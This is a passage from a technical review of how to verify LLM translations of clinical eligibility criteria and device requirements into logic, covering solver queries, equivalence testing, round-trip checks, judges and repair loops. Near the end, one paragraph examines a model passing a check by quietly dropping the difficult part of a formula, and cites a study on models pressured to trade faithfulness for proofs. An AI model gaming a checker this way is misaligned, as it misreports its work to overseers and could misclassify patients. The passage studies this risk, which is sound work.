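*VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) applied a span check to 578 real clinical notes, looking for six symptoms of colorectal cancer and a family history of the disease. Its program grades each quotation from "strong", for an exact match, down to "none", and ignores quotations of five or fewer characters. It would therefore ignore "T2DM" but accept "T2DM diagnosed 2023". It would also accept "on dialysis", which is in the invented note but describes the father.

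For this reason, VERGE has a language model read the whole note and judge whether the finding applies to this patient at the relevant time. When it reports a finding as absent, it searches the note for text that affirms it. Precision rose from 0.764 with a single extraction step to 0.849, and VERGE sent 1.5% of claims to a person for review. These figures cover the whole process, so they don't show how much the span check contributed. A rule-based tool that uses cue words for negation, time and person had almost the same precision, 0.846, but missed nearly 40% of the findings.

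### Numbers and negation words

A program can also list the numbers in the text and look for them in the formula. The invented criterion contains 18, 65, 2, "five" and 9. The program has to read "five" as 5 and recognise that the 2 is part of a disease name. If the translator drops the upper age limit, the program reports that 65 is missing from the formula. It can also look for numbers in the formula that are not in the text, which would have flagged the age limit of 19 that SatIR added to a group of adults.

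Number matching gives the wrong result for the note's HbA1c value. If a parser drops the unit and records 65, it passes the check because 65 is in the note, but a correct conversion to 8.1% raises an alarm. To avoid this, the program has to convert the value itself and look for 8.1.

Negation words are harder to match. Counting them doesn't work, because ¬(severe renal impairment ∧ ¬on dialysis) contains two "nots" and the equivalent "severe renal impairment → on dialysis" contains none. A better check counts the negations that apply to each atom, including the one implied by "if", as with broader and narrower concepts. In both formulas, severe renal impairment should have an odd number and dialysis an even number.

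| Formula for the exclusion | Severe renal impairment | On dialysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬(severe ∧ ¬dialysis) | odd | even | passes, correctly |
| severe → dialysis | odd | even | passes, correctly |
| ¬severe ∧ ¬dialysis | odd | odd | flagged |
| ¬(severe ∧ dialysis) | odd | odd | flagged |
| ¬severe | odd | absent | flagged |
| ¬severe ∧ dialysis | odd | even | passes, wrongly |

The last formula requires every patient to be on dialysis, yet it passes because the count doesn't distinguish "and" from "or". SatIR already traces negations in this way, but uses the result to find the conditions sought in a trial.

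Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, tested similar rules on summaries of hospital stays. A program splits the summary and the patient's record into propositions, each with an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. It pairs each proposition in the summary with the most similar one in the record, and then applies six checks:

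| Check | Example of what it flags |
|---|---|
| Negation | the summary denies antibiotics that the record lists |
| Implication | pneumonia without any antibiotic treatment |
| Order in time | a fever that ended before discharge in the summary but not in the record |
| Mutual exclusivity | a patient on a breathing tube and breathing unaided at the same time |
| Numbers | creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL in the summary and 2.1 in the record |
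| Presence | a major treatment missing from the summary |

On 3,786 propositions, the program's "supported" verdicts had a precision of 0.890 and a recall of 0.823. The published figures imply that 944 propositions were unsupported and that the checks flagged 656 of them (69.5%). The checks also flagged 502 propositions that the record did support, so about 43% of the flags were wrong.

Zeba and colleagues also tested the method with each check removed in turn. Without the number check, precision fell to 0.747 and recall to 0.656. The fall in precision makes sense, but the fall in recall doesn't fit the method as described. A proposition counts as supported only if it passes every check, so removing one should not lower recall. The separate figures for each check are therefore doubtful.

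The propositions also have no field for the person they describe, so "father on dialysis" could match "on dialysis". Zeba and colleagues list cue words such as "denies" and "ruled out" but not "possible", so "possible neuropathy" could match "neuropathy".

### Four solver queries

Once a formula parses, a solver can look for faults in its logic. Hall and Eiers defined four queries for this, and each needs domain constraints, which are background facts about possible values. For the invented criterion, the constraints C and the rules could be:

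```
C:   0 ≤ age ≤ 120  ∧  3 ≤ HbA1c ≤ 20  ∧  years since diagnosis ≥ 0

r1:  age ≥ 18
r2:  age ≤ 65
r3:  type 2 diabetes  ∧  years since diagnosis ≤ 5
r4:  HbA1c < 9.0
r5:  severe renal impairment → on dialysis
```

For a rule of the form p → q, the queries are:

```
Global consistency:   C ∧ r1 ∧ … ∧ rn
Vacuousness:          C ∧ p
Violatability:        C ∧ p ∧ ¬q
Redundancy:           C ∧ (all the other rules) ∧ p ∧ ¬q
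```

If a rule r has no "if" part, ¬r replaces "p ∧ ¬q" and the vacuousness query doesn't apply. For all four queries, "sat" is reassuring and "unsat" indicates a possible fault.

A **global consistency** check tests whether any patient could meet all the rules. For the invented criterion, Z3 might return an example patient aged 40, diagnosed two years ago, with an HbA1c of 7%. If the translator swaps the age limits, the rules become age ≥ 65 and age ≤ 18, and Z3 returns "unsat". It can also return an unsat core, a set of conflicting rules, which here contains r1 and r2.

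The **vacuousness** check tests whether a rule's condition can ever arise. Severe renal impairment can occur, so r5 passes. Suppose the trial also required patients with an HbA1c above 64 mmol/mol to have seen a dietitian. If the translator drops the unit, the condition becomes "HbA1c > 64%". C rules this out, so the rule never applies.

**Violatability** tests whether a patient could break the rule. An HbA1c of 10% breaks r4, so r4 passes this check. If the translator joins the age limits with "or", no age breaks the combined rule, and Z3 returns "unsat".

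A **redundancy** check tests whether the other rules already enforce a given rule. A 40-year-old with severe renal impairment who is not on dialysis can satisfy r1 to r4 and break r5, so r5 is not redundant. If the translator keeps r5 but adds the rule "no severe renal impairment", r5 becomes redundant, and the unsat core contains the added rule, which wrongly rejects patients on dialysis.

Each of the last three queries adds conditions to the one before, so if the redundancy query returns "sat", the other two must as well. Those two are mainly useful for showing why a rule failed. Global consistency is separate. For example, the swapped age limits contradict each other, although neither makes the other redundant.

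A program should check the rules and the patient's facts for contradictions before it runs other queries, because a contradictory set of statements entails every statement. With swapped age limits, for example, Z3 would also report r3, r4 and r5 as redundant. Contradictory facts about a patient are more dangerous. If a parser records a man as both on dialysis and not on dialysis, the test of whether his note entails the criterion returns "unsat", which counts as proof that he is eligible.

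In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) describe a similar case in mathematics. Language models translated a formal statement back into English and judged it faithful, even though its assumptions contradicted each other. To find such cases, Mei and Douglas replace the conclusion of a finished proof with an arbitrary one. If the proof still works, the assumptions are probably contradictory.

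None of the four queries can detect a missing rule, because removing a rule from a satisfiable set leaves it satisfiable. If the translator drops r2, the upper age limit, all four still return "sat". The formula "severe renal impairment → ¬on dialysis", which reverses the exception, also passes all four.

### An audit of 64 machine requirements

Hall and Eiers ran the queries on 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had translated into SMT formulas. The requirements are rules about pumps, alarms and pressures, not patient notes or eligibility criteria, so the results don't show how often translations of clinical text fail.

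| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| Global consistency | satisfiable |
| Vacuousness | none of the 39 conditional requirements was vacuous |
| Violatability | all 64 could be broken |
| Redundancy | 2 of 64 were redundant |

One of the redundant requirements is that the machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the venous line falls below a limit while treatment is starting. Under another requirement, the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If the solver treats that as a fact, nothing can trigger the alarm. Similarly, in the second case, one requirement covers what happens when the conductivity of the dialysis fluid is out of range, and another requires it to stay in range.

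In both cases, the formulas encode something that should happen as something that always happens. An engineer who deleted the "redundant" alarm would remove the machine's response to a failure. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a reason to review a requirement, not as proof of an error.

They also wrote a faulty version of each requirement and put these into the set one at a time. For example, one requirement says the machine must disconnect the patient and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid falls below 33°C, and its faulty version requires the opposite. All 64 altered sets remained satisfiable, so the consistency query found none of the faults. Comparing each faulty formula with the original revealed 63 of the 64 faults, but there is usually no correct formula to compare a new translation with.

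### Comparing the checks

Stricter checking also flags more correct formulas. Mei and Douglas combined language-model reviews with numerical tests and their check for contradictory assumptions. On a set of statements about mathematical functions, 5 of the 105 statements their method accepted were wrong, compared with 28 of 178 when GPT-5.5 judged alone, but their method flagged 45.1% of the correct statements and GPT-5.5 flagged 17.6%. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes fixed-rule checkers for formal mathematics problems that raised 4,833 findings and proved 399 issues. On one set of problems, a language model's review reduced the findings from 427 to 277 without removing any confirmed errors.

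The table applies the checks to errors in the invented criterion and note. "Sometimes" means the result depends on the values, the domain constraints or the list of cue words. For example, a list that includes "possible" and "father" could catch the last two errors. A dash means the formula failed to load before it reached the check.

| Error | Syntax and types | Ranges and units | Quoted words | Numbers and cue words | Solver queries |
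|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket or wrong type | caught | – | – | – | – |
| Swapped age limits | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Missing upper age limit | missed | missed | missed | caught | missed |
| Missing condition without a number | missed | missed | missed | sometimes | missed |
| Invented condition | missed | missed | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes |
| Wrong scope of "unless" | missed | missed | missed | sometimes | missed |
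| "And" and "or" confused | missed | missed | missed | missed | sometimes |
| "<" instead of "≤" | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Lost unit | missed | sometimes | missed | missed | sometimes |
| Possible finding recorded as certain | missed | missed | missed | sometimes | missed |
| Relative's condition given to the patient | missed | missed | missed | sometimes | missed |

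## Checks that compare the formula with its source

The solver queries can't detect a reversed dialysis exception because they examine only the formula, not the criterion's text. To find that kind of error, a program needs another representation of what the criterion means. It can generate a second formula with the same model, derive one from a grammar, use a different model, or run the formula on patients whose correct results are known. When the other representation is also a formula, a solver can compare the two exactly.

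### Testing two formulas for equivalence

Two formulas are equivalent if they admit exactly the same patients. A solver tests this by searching for a patient on whom they differ, once in each direction:

```
A ∧ ¬B      a patient whom A admits and B rejects
B ∧ ¬A      a patient whom B admits and A rejects
```

If both queries are unsatisfiable, no such patient exists and the formulas are equivalent. If either is satisfiable, the solver can return a witness. For the invented exclusion, let A be the faithful formula and B the version that treats "unless on dialysis" as a second exclusion:

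```
(declare-const severe_renal_impairment Bool)
(declare-const on_dialysis Bool)
(define-fun A () Bool
  (not (and severe_renal_impairment (not on_dialysis))))
(define-fun B () Bool
  (and (not severe_renal_impairment) (not on_dialysis)))

(push)
(assert (and A (not B)))
(check-sat)                                        ; sat
(get-value (severe_renal_impairment on_dialysis))  ; e.g. true, true
(pop)

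(push)
(assert (and B (not A)))
(check-sat)                                        ; unsat
(pop)
```

The "push" and "pop" lines keep the two queries separate. The witness is a patient with severe renal impairment who is on dialysis, whom the trial accepts and B rejects. The second query finds nobody, so B is strictly narrower than A. Other versions of the exclusion give other patterns:

| Formula compared with A | Admitted by A only | Admitted by the other formula only |
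|---|---|---|
| ¬severe ∧ ¬dialysis | anyone on dialysis | nobody |
| ¬severe | severe impairment, on dialysis | nobody |
| ¬(severe ∧ dialysis) | severe impairment, on dialysis | severe impairment, not on dialysis |
| severe → dialysis | nobody | nobody |

Only the last formula is equivalent to A. The solver can't determine which of two differing formulas is faithful, but the witness reduces the question to whether a single patient meets the criterion, which a person can answer without reading any logic.

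The result depends on the background facts in the query. For example, "age ≤ 65" and "age < 66" are equivalent only if age is a whole number. Hall and Eiers therefore add their domain constraints to both queries. The two formulas must also use the same variable names, or Z3 will report differences that don't exist.

### Why shared symbols are a poor measure

Researchers who test translation models often have a correct reference formula for each sentence, and many score a model by how many pieces its formula shares with the reference. A simple version of this score counts symbols, ignoring brackets. The reference formula for one exclusion, ¬(severe ∧ ¬dialysis), has five symbols. The wrong formula ¬(severe ∧ dialysis) has four, all of which match, so its F1 score is 0.89. The formula severe → dialysis is logically equivalent to the reference but shares only its two atoms with it, so it scores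 0.50.

In *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025) measured the difference between overlap and logical equivalence. Models translated 2,580 everyday English sentences into first-order logic. A program scored each formula's overlap with a reference formula, and a theorem prover tested whether the two formulas entailed each other.

| Model | Overlap (F1) | Equivalent to the reference |
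|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, trained on the task | 0.880 | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o, five examples in the prompt | 0.816 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5, five examples in the prompt | 0.803 | 51.4% |

The overlap score also does not show the type of error. It gives 0.5 both to a formula that turns "jumps" into "jumps high" and to one that mixes up the eater and the food. It gives 0 both to a formula that contradicts the reference and to one about something unrelated.

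The share of equivalent formulas probably understates how many translations were good. Wrong predicate names were one of the two most common faults in a review of T5-Base's errors. The examples include "loud" for "loudly", which a prover treats as unrelated words. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and another parser, not a person, generated the reference formulas. A fixed vocabulary would remove many of the naming mismatches but not the errors in meaning.

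With a fixed vocabulary and a correct formula to compare against, equivalence testing finds most changes. Hall and Eiers planted 256 faults in their haemodialysis machine requirements, based on types of failure in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration:

| Planted fault | Found |
|---|---|
| suppressed alarm trigger | 64 of 64 |
| missing condition on a change of mode | 63 of 64 |
| wrong value | 62 of 64 |
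| breached limit | 60 of 64 |

That makes 249 of 256, or 97.3%. In the smaller test, which had 64 faults, the one miss was a change that the fixed list of variables couldn't express. A new eligibility criterion has no correct formula to compare with, so a program has to get the second formula some other way.

### Repeated formalisation

The simplest check compares several formulas that the model writes for the same text. VERIMED, Hall and Eiers' system, has Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalise each requirement five times independently, with more random sampling so that the answers can vary. Z3 then compares the formulas in pairs. If any two differ, VERIMED flags the requirement as ambiguous, shows the model cases where the formulas disagree, and has it reword the requirement. This repeats until all five formulas agree, and a person can then edit the new wording.

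VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements (18.8%). One pair of requirements sets an air limit of 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min". The sampled formulas treated a flow of exactly 200 mL/min differently. The formulas for a temperature "within 33 to 40°C" differed over whether 33 and 40 were allowed. In the invented criterion, "aged 18 to 65" could cause the same kind of difference, with a 65-year-old as the witness.

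After rewording, each of the 12 requirements gave a single formula. The paper lists more than five distinct formulas for the original wording of three of them. Five samples can't produce that many, so the number of samples behind these results is uncertain.

Formulas can agree after a requirement is reworded even if the new wording is wrong. One original requirement says that a pump delivers anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The reworded version mentions only the set rate and adds that the patient must be connected. The formulas agree because the model removed one of the options. For a trial criterion, only the trial's investigators can decide whether the new wording is right, and a hospital that rewrites the text may screen patients against slightly different criteria.

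Repeated sampling works well against random errors. Suppose a model misreads a criterion 20% of the time, independently on each attempt and always in the same way. The chance that all five samples are wrong is:

```
0.2^5 = 0.00032 ≈ 0.03%
```

If each of five samples is independently right 80% of the time, all five are right about 33% of the time (0.8^5). In the other 67% of cases, the samples disagree and the check flags the criterion. Only about one in a thousand of the criteria that pass is wrong.

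The result is very different if the misreading is systematic. Suppose the model misreads 20% of criteria the same way every time and always reads the other 80% correctly. All five samples then agree on every criterion, so the check flags nothing, and 20% of the formulas that pass are wrong. Taking more samples doesn't help. Real models probably make both kinds of error, and the repeated wrong answers in Jullien and colleagues' benchmark suggest that systematic errors can be common. Using several different models may help, but they learn from similar text and may misread "unless" in the same way.

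### Round-trip translation

A round-trip check translates the formula back into words, formalises those words, and tests whether the new formula is equivalent to the first. The model must not see the original sentence during the second and third steps, or it could simply copy from it. Here is how the check treats two formulas for the invented exclusion:

| Step | Faithful first formula | Exception misread as a second exclusion |
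|---|---|---|
| Formalise the text | ¬(severe ∧ ¬dialysis) | ¬severe ∧ ¬dialysis |
| Translate back | "Anyone with severe renal impairment must be on dialysis." | "Patients must have no severe renal impairment and must not be on dialysis." |
| Formalise again | severe → dialysis | ¬severe ∧ ¬dialysis |
| Equivalent? | yes | yes |

The wrong formula passes because the two later steps start from it and not from the text. If the model makes no mistakes in those steps, any first formula passes, however unfaithful. A failed check therefore shows directly only that the meaning changed at some step. It is a useful warning if the sentences the model struggles to translate back and forth are also the ones it mistranslates at the start.

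All 64 of Hall and Eiers' machine requirements passed the round-trip check, including the two that the redundancy query had flagged, so the check did not detect that problem. On a second set, for a patient-controlled pain relief pump, 135 of 144 requirements passed at first (93.75%). The mismatches included dropped "else" branches, confused alarm codes and missing conditions from tables. One round of repair brought the total to 144, but it changed the reconstructed formulas to match the originals, which doesn't test whether the originals are correct.

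Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, examined whether passing predicts faithfulness. They used 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, which, like eligibility criteria, are full of conditions and exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each translated the rules with a fixed vocabulary, and Z3 compared the first and last formulas. Every comparison took less than a second. Before any repair, the share that passed was:

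| Rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Wildlife | 62.3% | 67.1% |

A small entailment model separately compared each original rule with its back-translation. A rule had "drifted" if the model classed the two versions as unrelated or contradictory. Drift occurred in 15.1% of the rules that passed and 24.1% of those that failed. Failing is therefore a warning sign, but most failing rules showed no drift, and some passing rules did.

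The entailment model is a noisy measure, so one author also judged whether 25 of Claude's formulas were faithful, without seeing the solver's result. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, as were eight of the 11 that had failed. If passing were unrelated to faithfulness, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The four imperfect formulas each had one detail wrong, such as a bound, a qualifier or a scope. The team rated these errors minor, but in an eligibility criterion a wrong bound can exclude a patient.

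Some rules never passed, even after repeated repair. The four recurring types were exception clauses, nested "and" and "or" conditions, thresholds that depend on another variable, and concepts missing from the vocabulary. All of them occur in eligibility criteria too. With exception clauses, the model would restate the exception as a positive rule and then formalise the opposite meaning. In the invented criterion, "unless on dialysis" could come back as "patients on dialysis are eligible", and the next formula might require dialysis for everyone. So the first formula could be correct and still fail the check.

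### Certification by a grammar

If the second formula comes from a method that doesn't use a language model, the two are much less likely to share an error. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, get it from the English Resource Grammar, a large set of grammatical rules that linguists wrote by hand. Their program works as follows:

1. It checks that the language model's formula is well formed.
2. The grammar produces every analysis of the sentence that its rules permit, up to a limit.
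3. A second tool lists the possible scopes of words such as "every", "a" and "not".
4. Fixed rules turn each resulting reading into a formula.
5. The program matches the names in the two formulas, for example "saw" and "see".
6. Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of the readings.

"Every student read a book" has two readings, because the students may have read the same book or different ones. FOL-Proof accepts a formula for either reading, whereas a test against a single reference formula would reject one of the two.

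| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Certified | the formula is equivalent to at least one reading |
| Not derivable | the search finished, and no supported reading matches |
| Abstain | the search was incomplete, the grammar rules didn't cover the sentence, or Z3 couldn't decide |
| Invalid candidate | the formula breaks the rules of the logic |

Clark and Katz tested the program on 2,000 sentence–formula pairs that they built to be long and difficult. Half of the formulas were correct, and half contained one planted error. They compared the program with three small language models acting as judges and with round-trip checks by the same models.

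| Method | Correct formulas accepted | Wrong formulas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% |
| Best single judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Majority of three judges | 99.9% | 26.8% |
| Round trip, majority of three models | 0.9% | 98.8% |

The judges accepted nearly everything, while the round trip accepted almost nothing. All three models are small and date from 2024, so these figures don't show how current models would perform. The 100% score on FOL-Proof is also easier to reach than it looks, because a program generated the test sentences from a limited set of patterns.

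Coverage is the main limitation. On ProofWriter, the set of short machine-generated sentences that LINC also used, FOL-Proof certified 77.8% of the correct formulas and abstained on the rest. When Clark and Katz let a reasoning program answer a question only if every sentence in it was certified, all of its answers were right, but it answered only 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions, and 70.2% and 56.7% on two similar benchmarks. Trials have the same problem because they contain many criteria. If a tool certified 90% of criteria, it would certify every criterion in about 40% of trials, based on the average of 8.7 criteria per trial in VERDICT's audit (0.9^8.7).

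Coverage of clinical text would probably be much lower. FOL-Proof's logic has no arithmetic, so "HbA1c below 9%" falls outside it, and the fixed rules exclude most statements about time. The program also doesn't match synonyms, and "T2DM diagnosed 2023" isn't a complete sentence. The invented exclusion is a better candidate because it needs only "not", "and" and two conditions, although someone would have to write rules for the vocabulary first. Clark and Katz needed a separate set of rules for each benchmark, and a language model helped write them.

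A certificate shows that the grammar permits a reading, but the writer may have meant another one. In tests on formulas from language models, all the disagreements with the reference answers on two benchmarks were of this type. FOL-Proof certified "As are not B" as "not every A is B", although most people would take it to mean that no A is B. The same could happen with an exclusion criterion that mentions "renal and hepatic disease", since a grammar may permit the reading in which a patient must have both to be excluded.

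### A model as judge

A language model can also read the sentence and the formula together and decide whether they match. This works on any text, and unlike in the round trip, the model rereads the source. But the judge may make the same mistake as the translator.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained *FormalRx*, a judge for formal mathematics. It gives a verdict, classifies the error as one of 28 types, locates it and proposes a corrected formula. The types include missing variable limits, confused connectives and wrong ranges, all of which also occur in clinical formulas. The researchers made training data by having Claude Sonnet 4 insert errors into correct formulas. The eight-billion-parameter version identified the type of error with an F1 score of 0.71, located the error 75% of the time and repaired the formula correctly 73% of the time.

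FormalRx's F1 score for the verdict was 0.88, only slightly above the roughly 0.86 that a judge would score by calling every formula wrong, because about three quarters of the test formulas were wrong. FormalRx caught 83.6% of the wrong formulas and, based on its precision, also flagged about 18% of the correct ones. On an outside set of mathematics problems with naturally occurring errors, its F1 score fell to 0.60, below GPT-5-mini's 0.74.

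The same error rates would have a different effect on eligibility criteria, where most formulas are right. Suppose that 94.3% of 100 formulas are correct, as in VERDICT's audit, and that a judge performs as FormalRx did on its own test set:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 wrong formulas | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| 94.3 correct formulas | 17.2 | 77.1 |

The share of wrong formulas among those that pass would fall from 5.7% to about 1.2%, but staff would have to review 22 flagged criteria to find about five errors.

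An entailment model can also judge the formula, with less computation. It compares two sentences, so a program first translates the formula back into words and then tests entailment in both directions. If the formula omits the upper age limit, the source's "aged 18 to 65" entails the back-translation's "aged 18 or over", but the reverse fails. If the formula adds an invented condition, the source no longer entails the back-translation. Amrollahi and colleagues found that their entailment model often misclassified wordy back-translations of faithful formulas as stricter rules. In Clark and Katz's test, a two-way entailment check accepted only 30.7% of the correct formulas and rejected 76.9% of the wrong ones.

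### Running the formula on labelled patients

If the right answer for each patient is available, a program can check the formula without comparing texts, by running it on patient data and counting the mistakes. *CodeClinic* (Ossowski, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. A language model reads a guideline for a concept such as sepsis, explores the database and writes a Python function that extracts the concept for any patient. A second agent runs the function on about 100 labelled cases, and the system accepts it if more than 90% of the answers are right. Otherwise, the system returns the errors to the first model, which tries again, and keeps the best version from all the rounds.

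The labels also supply details that the text doesn't specify. Hospitals define concepts such as sepsis differently, and the labelled cases show which definition this hospital uses. A function tuned to one hospital's labels may therefore be wrong at another.

With the finished functions, a small Qwen model answered 45.3% of new questions correctly, compared with 38.1% when it wrote its own queries. Its accuracy with the functions was 51.2% on concepts that come straight from the record and 34.1% on concepts that depend on several others. These scores also reflect mistakes in choosing and using the functions, so they don't show how many of the accepted functions were faithful.

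The 90% threshold can miss errors in rare exceptions. Suppose one patient in 50 has severe renal impairment and is on dialysis. A formula whose only error is to reject all of them is still right for 98% of patients, so it passes. If only one patient in 500 is in that group, there is an 82% chance that a random sample of 100 contains none (0.998^100). Ossowski and colleagues acknowledge that their check may miss rare cases.

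Choosing the test patients deliberately would solve much of this problem. The exclusion has only two atoms, so four patients cover every combination, and a formula that gets any of them wrong is unfaithful. For longer criteria, a solver can generate such patients, including some exactly at a numerical limit. When two formulas disagree, it can also return a patient they classify differently. Someone still has to read the criterion and supply the right answer for each patient.

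The following table shows how the checks would treat a formula that reads "unless on dialysis" as a second exclusion:

| Check | Model misreads "unless" one time in five | Model misreads it every time |
|---|---|---|
| Five formalisations | flags the criterion about two times in three | passes the wrong formula |
| Round trip | usually passes a wrong first formula | passes the wrong formula |
| Grammar | rejects a wrong formula if it covers the sentence | same |
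| Second model as judge | usually rejects it if the judge reads "unless" correctly | same, but the judge may share the misreading |
| 100 random patients, 90% threshold | probably passes a wrong formula | same |
| The four kidney and dialysis combinations | rejects a wrong formula | same |

### Repair after a failed check

When a check fails, a system can return the result to the model and ask for a correction. The content of this feedback makes a large difference. Hall and Eiers tested this on 65 questions about what a haemodialysis machine must do in a given situation, such as when the dialysis fluid reaches 43°C. The model had to mark every possible action as true or false. Z3 then tested whether the answer followed from the formulas for the machine's requirements, and the model had up to five chances to correct a rejected answer.

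| Feedback after a rejected answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 55.4% |
| a message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
| the requirements it violated | 80.0% |
| the requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

At 43°C the machine must disconnect the dialyser, switch to bypass mode and sound an alarm. If the model marks only the alarm as true, Z3 returns a counterexample in which bypass mode is also active. This helps the model find its mistake, but it nearly reveals the answer.

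The loop repairs answers but doesn't change the formulas. An answer counts as correct if it follows from the formulas, so if a formula were wrong, the loop would push the model towards a wrong answer and score it as right. The rise from 55.4% to 98.5% is therefore not evidence that counterexamples make translations more faithful.

Clark and Katz tested whether a model could repair 500 translations that FOL-Proof had rejected. With up to three attempts at each, the model fixed 4.8% when told only to try again and 22.8% when given a short description of the fault. It fixed 62.6% when it also saw the formulas that the grammar permitted, but in that case it was largely copying from what it had been shown.

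Amrollahi and colleagues repair one step of the round trip at a time. When the first and last formulas differ, a language model compares the original text, the first formula, the back-translation and the last formula, and names the earliest step that changed the meaning. The system redoes that step with an explanation of the fault, and then everything after it. It stops after three rounds. They compared this with starting the whole round trip again:

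| Rules | Model | No repair | Start again | Find the faulty step and repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

The figures are the shares of rules that pass the equivalence check. Targeted repair worked better for Claude, although its small lead on the wildlife rules disappeared in two repeat runs. GPT-5.2 did worse because it attributed the error to the first step in 83% of its diagnoses on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules. Much of this came from a prompt that told it to check the steps in order. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the shares rose to 90.7% and 94.7%.

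A higher pass rate can overstate how much the formulas improved. Claude attributed the failure to the last step in 55% of its diagnoses for the traffic rules and 60% for the wildlife rules. Repairing that step changes only the formula used for the comparison and leaves the first formula unchanged. The repair removes a false alarm if the diagnosis is right, but a real warning if the first formula was at fault. The human judge independently diagnosed 11 failures and chose the same step as the system in seven.

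A model could also satisfy a check by changing what the formula means, most simply by dropping the difficult part. If it reduced the invented exclusion to "no severe renal impairment", repeated samples would agree and the round-trip check would pass. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as when the model reached agreement on the anticoagulant requirement by leaving out "set volume".

There is little direct evidence on whether models do this deliberately. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, summarise an experiment on 303 logic problems in which the prompts encouraged models to produce a proof even at the cost of faithfulness. The models tended to report failure instead, and 87% to 99% of their formal output compiled. Finding a proof is a different task from revising one clinical formula until a checker accepts it, so these results may not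 apply to clinical translation.

Amrollahi and colleagues' data allow an indirect test of whether repair produced formulas that passed without being faithful. If it did, the share of passing rules with drift should have risen. Before repair, the entailment model found drift in 39 of 258 passing rules, across both models and both sets of rules. After targeted repair, it found drift in 57 of 378. Both rates are 15.1%, so by this measure the rules that repair added were no worse than those that had passed at the start. The measure is noisy and could miss a dropped exception, so this result is evidence only against large changes in meaning.

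A system can also use the equivalence test to compare each repaired formula with the version before the repair. If the repair dropped the dialysis exception, Z3 would return an example patient with severe renal impairment who is on dialysis, whom the old formula admits and the new one rejects. Whoever approves the repair can then check that case against the criterion.

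## Effects on clinical decisions and the role of clinician review

A translation error harms a patient only if it changes a decision. Researchers have compared solver-based systems with language models that read the same text and answer directly, to find out whether formal logic improves decisions overall.

### Eligibility decisions with and without a solver

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* compares VERDICT with several matchers that use only a language model. With GPT-4.1, the strongest of these by F1 is a single direct prompt, the best of six that the developers tried, which asks the model to assess each criterion and then give a verdict. With the weaker GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the strongest is ZSPM, the existing matcher that the developers also used in their policy test. On 552 patient–trial pairs, after a clinician had reviewed some of the reference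 answers, the results were:

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | VERDICT | 0.927 | 0.877 | 0.902 |
| GPT-4.1 | direct prompt | 0.850 | 0.924 | 0.886 |
| GPT-4.1 | ZSPM | 0.803 | 0.866 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4o | VERDICT | 0.797 | 0.881 | 0.837 |
| GPT-4o | direct prompt | 0.938 | 0.653 | 0.770 |
| GPT-4o | ZSPM | 0.775 | 0.834 | 0.803 |
| GPT-4o-mini | VERDICT | 0.802 | 0.715 | 0.756 |
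| GPT-4o-mini | direct prompt | 0.957 | 0.318 | 0.477 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ZSPM | 0.541 | 0.949 | 0.689 |

With GPT-4.1, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.873 to 0.927 for VERDICT and 0.857 to 0.912 for the direct prompt). VERDICT alone matched the reference answer on about 45 pairs, and the direct prompt alone did so on about 32. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six.

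VERDICT's F1 lead over the best language-only method grows as the model gets weaker, from 0.016 with GPT-4.1 to 0.034 with GPT-4o and 0.067 with GPT-4o-mini, although the confidence intervals overlap in all three cases. VERDICT replaces one long judgement with many small questions about single facts, which probably helps a weak model more than a strong one. If so, the lead could shrink further with newer models.

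On a second set of 363 pairs with human labels, VERDICT's F1 was 0.04 to 0.10 higher than that of the best language-only method, depending on the model. The hosted models in this test, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, ran at the lowest reasoning setting, which may have handicapped methods that need the model to reason through the whole decision. Using a solver did not guarantee an advantage, since another solver-based method, adapted from general reasoning problems, scored 0.700 with GPT-5-mini, below the direct prompt's 0.776.

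The reference answers for the 552 pairs are also questionable, because the prompts for the five GPT-5 judges included anonymised explanations from the systems being compared.

The ten verdicts that parsing errors changed are a small part of VERDICT's 59 disagreements with the human labels. The full breakdown, with GPT-5-mini as the model, is:

| Source of the disagreement | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| Facts missing from the patient's record | 31 |
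| Benchmark labels that reflect relevance more than strict eligibility | 14 |
| Errors in translating the trial | 10 |
| Requirements that no record could settle, such as practical arrangements | 3 |
| Trial text without its inclusion criteria | 1 |

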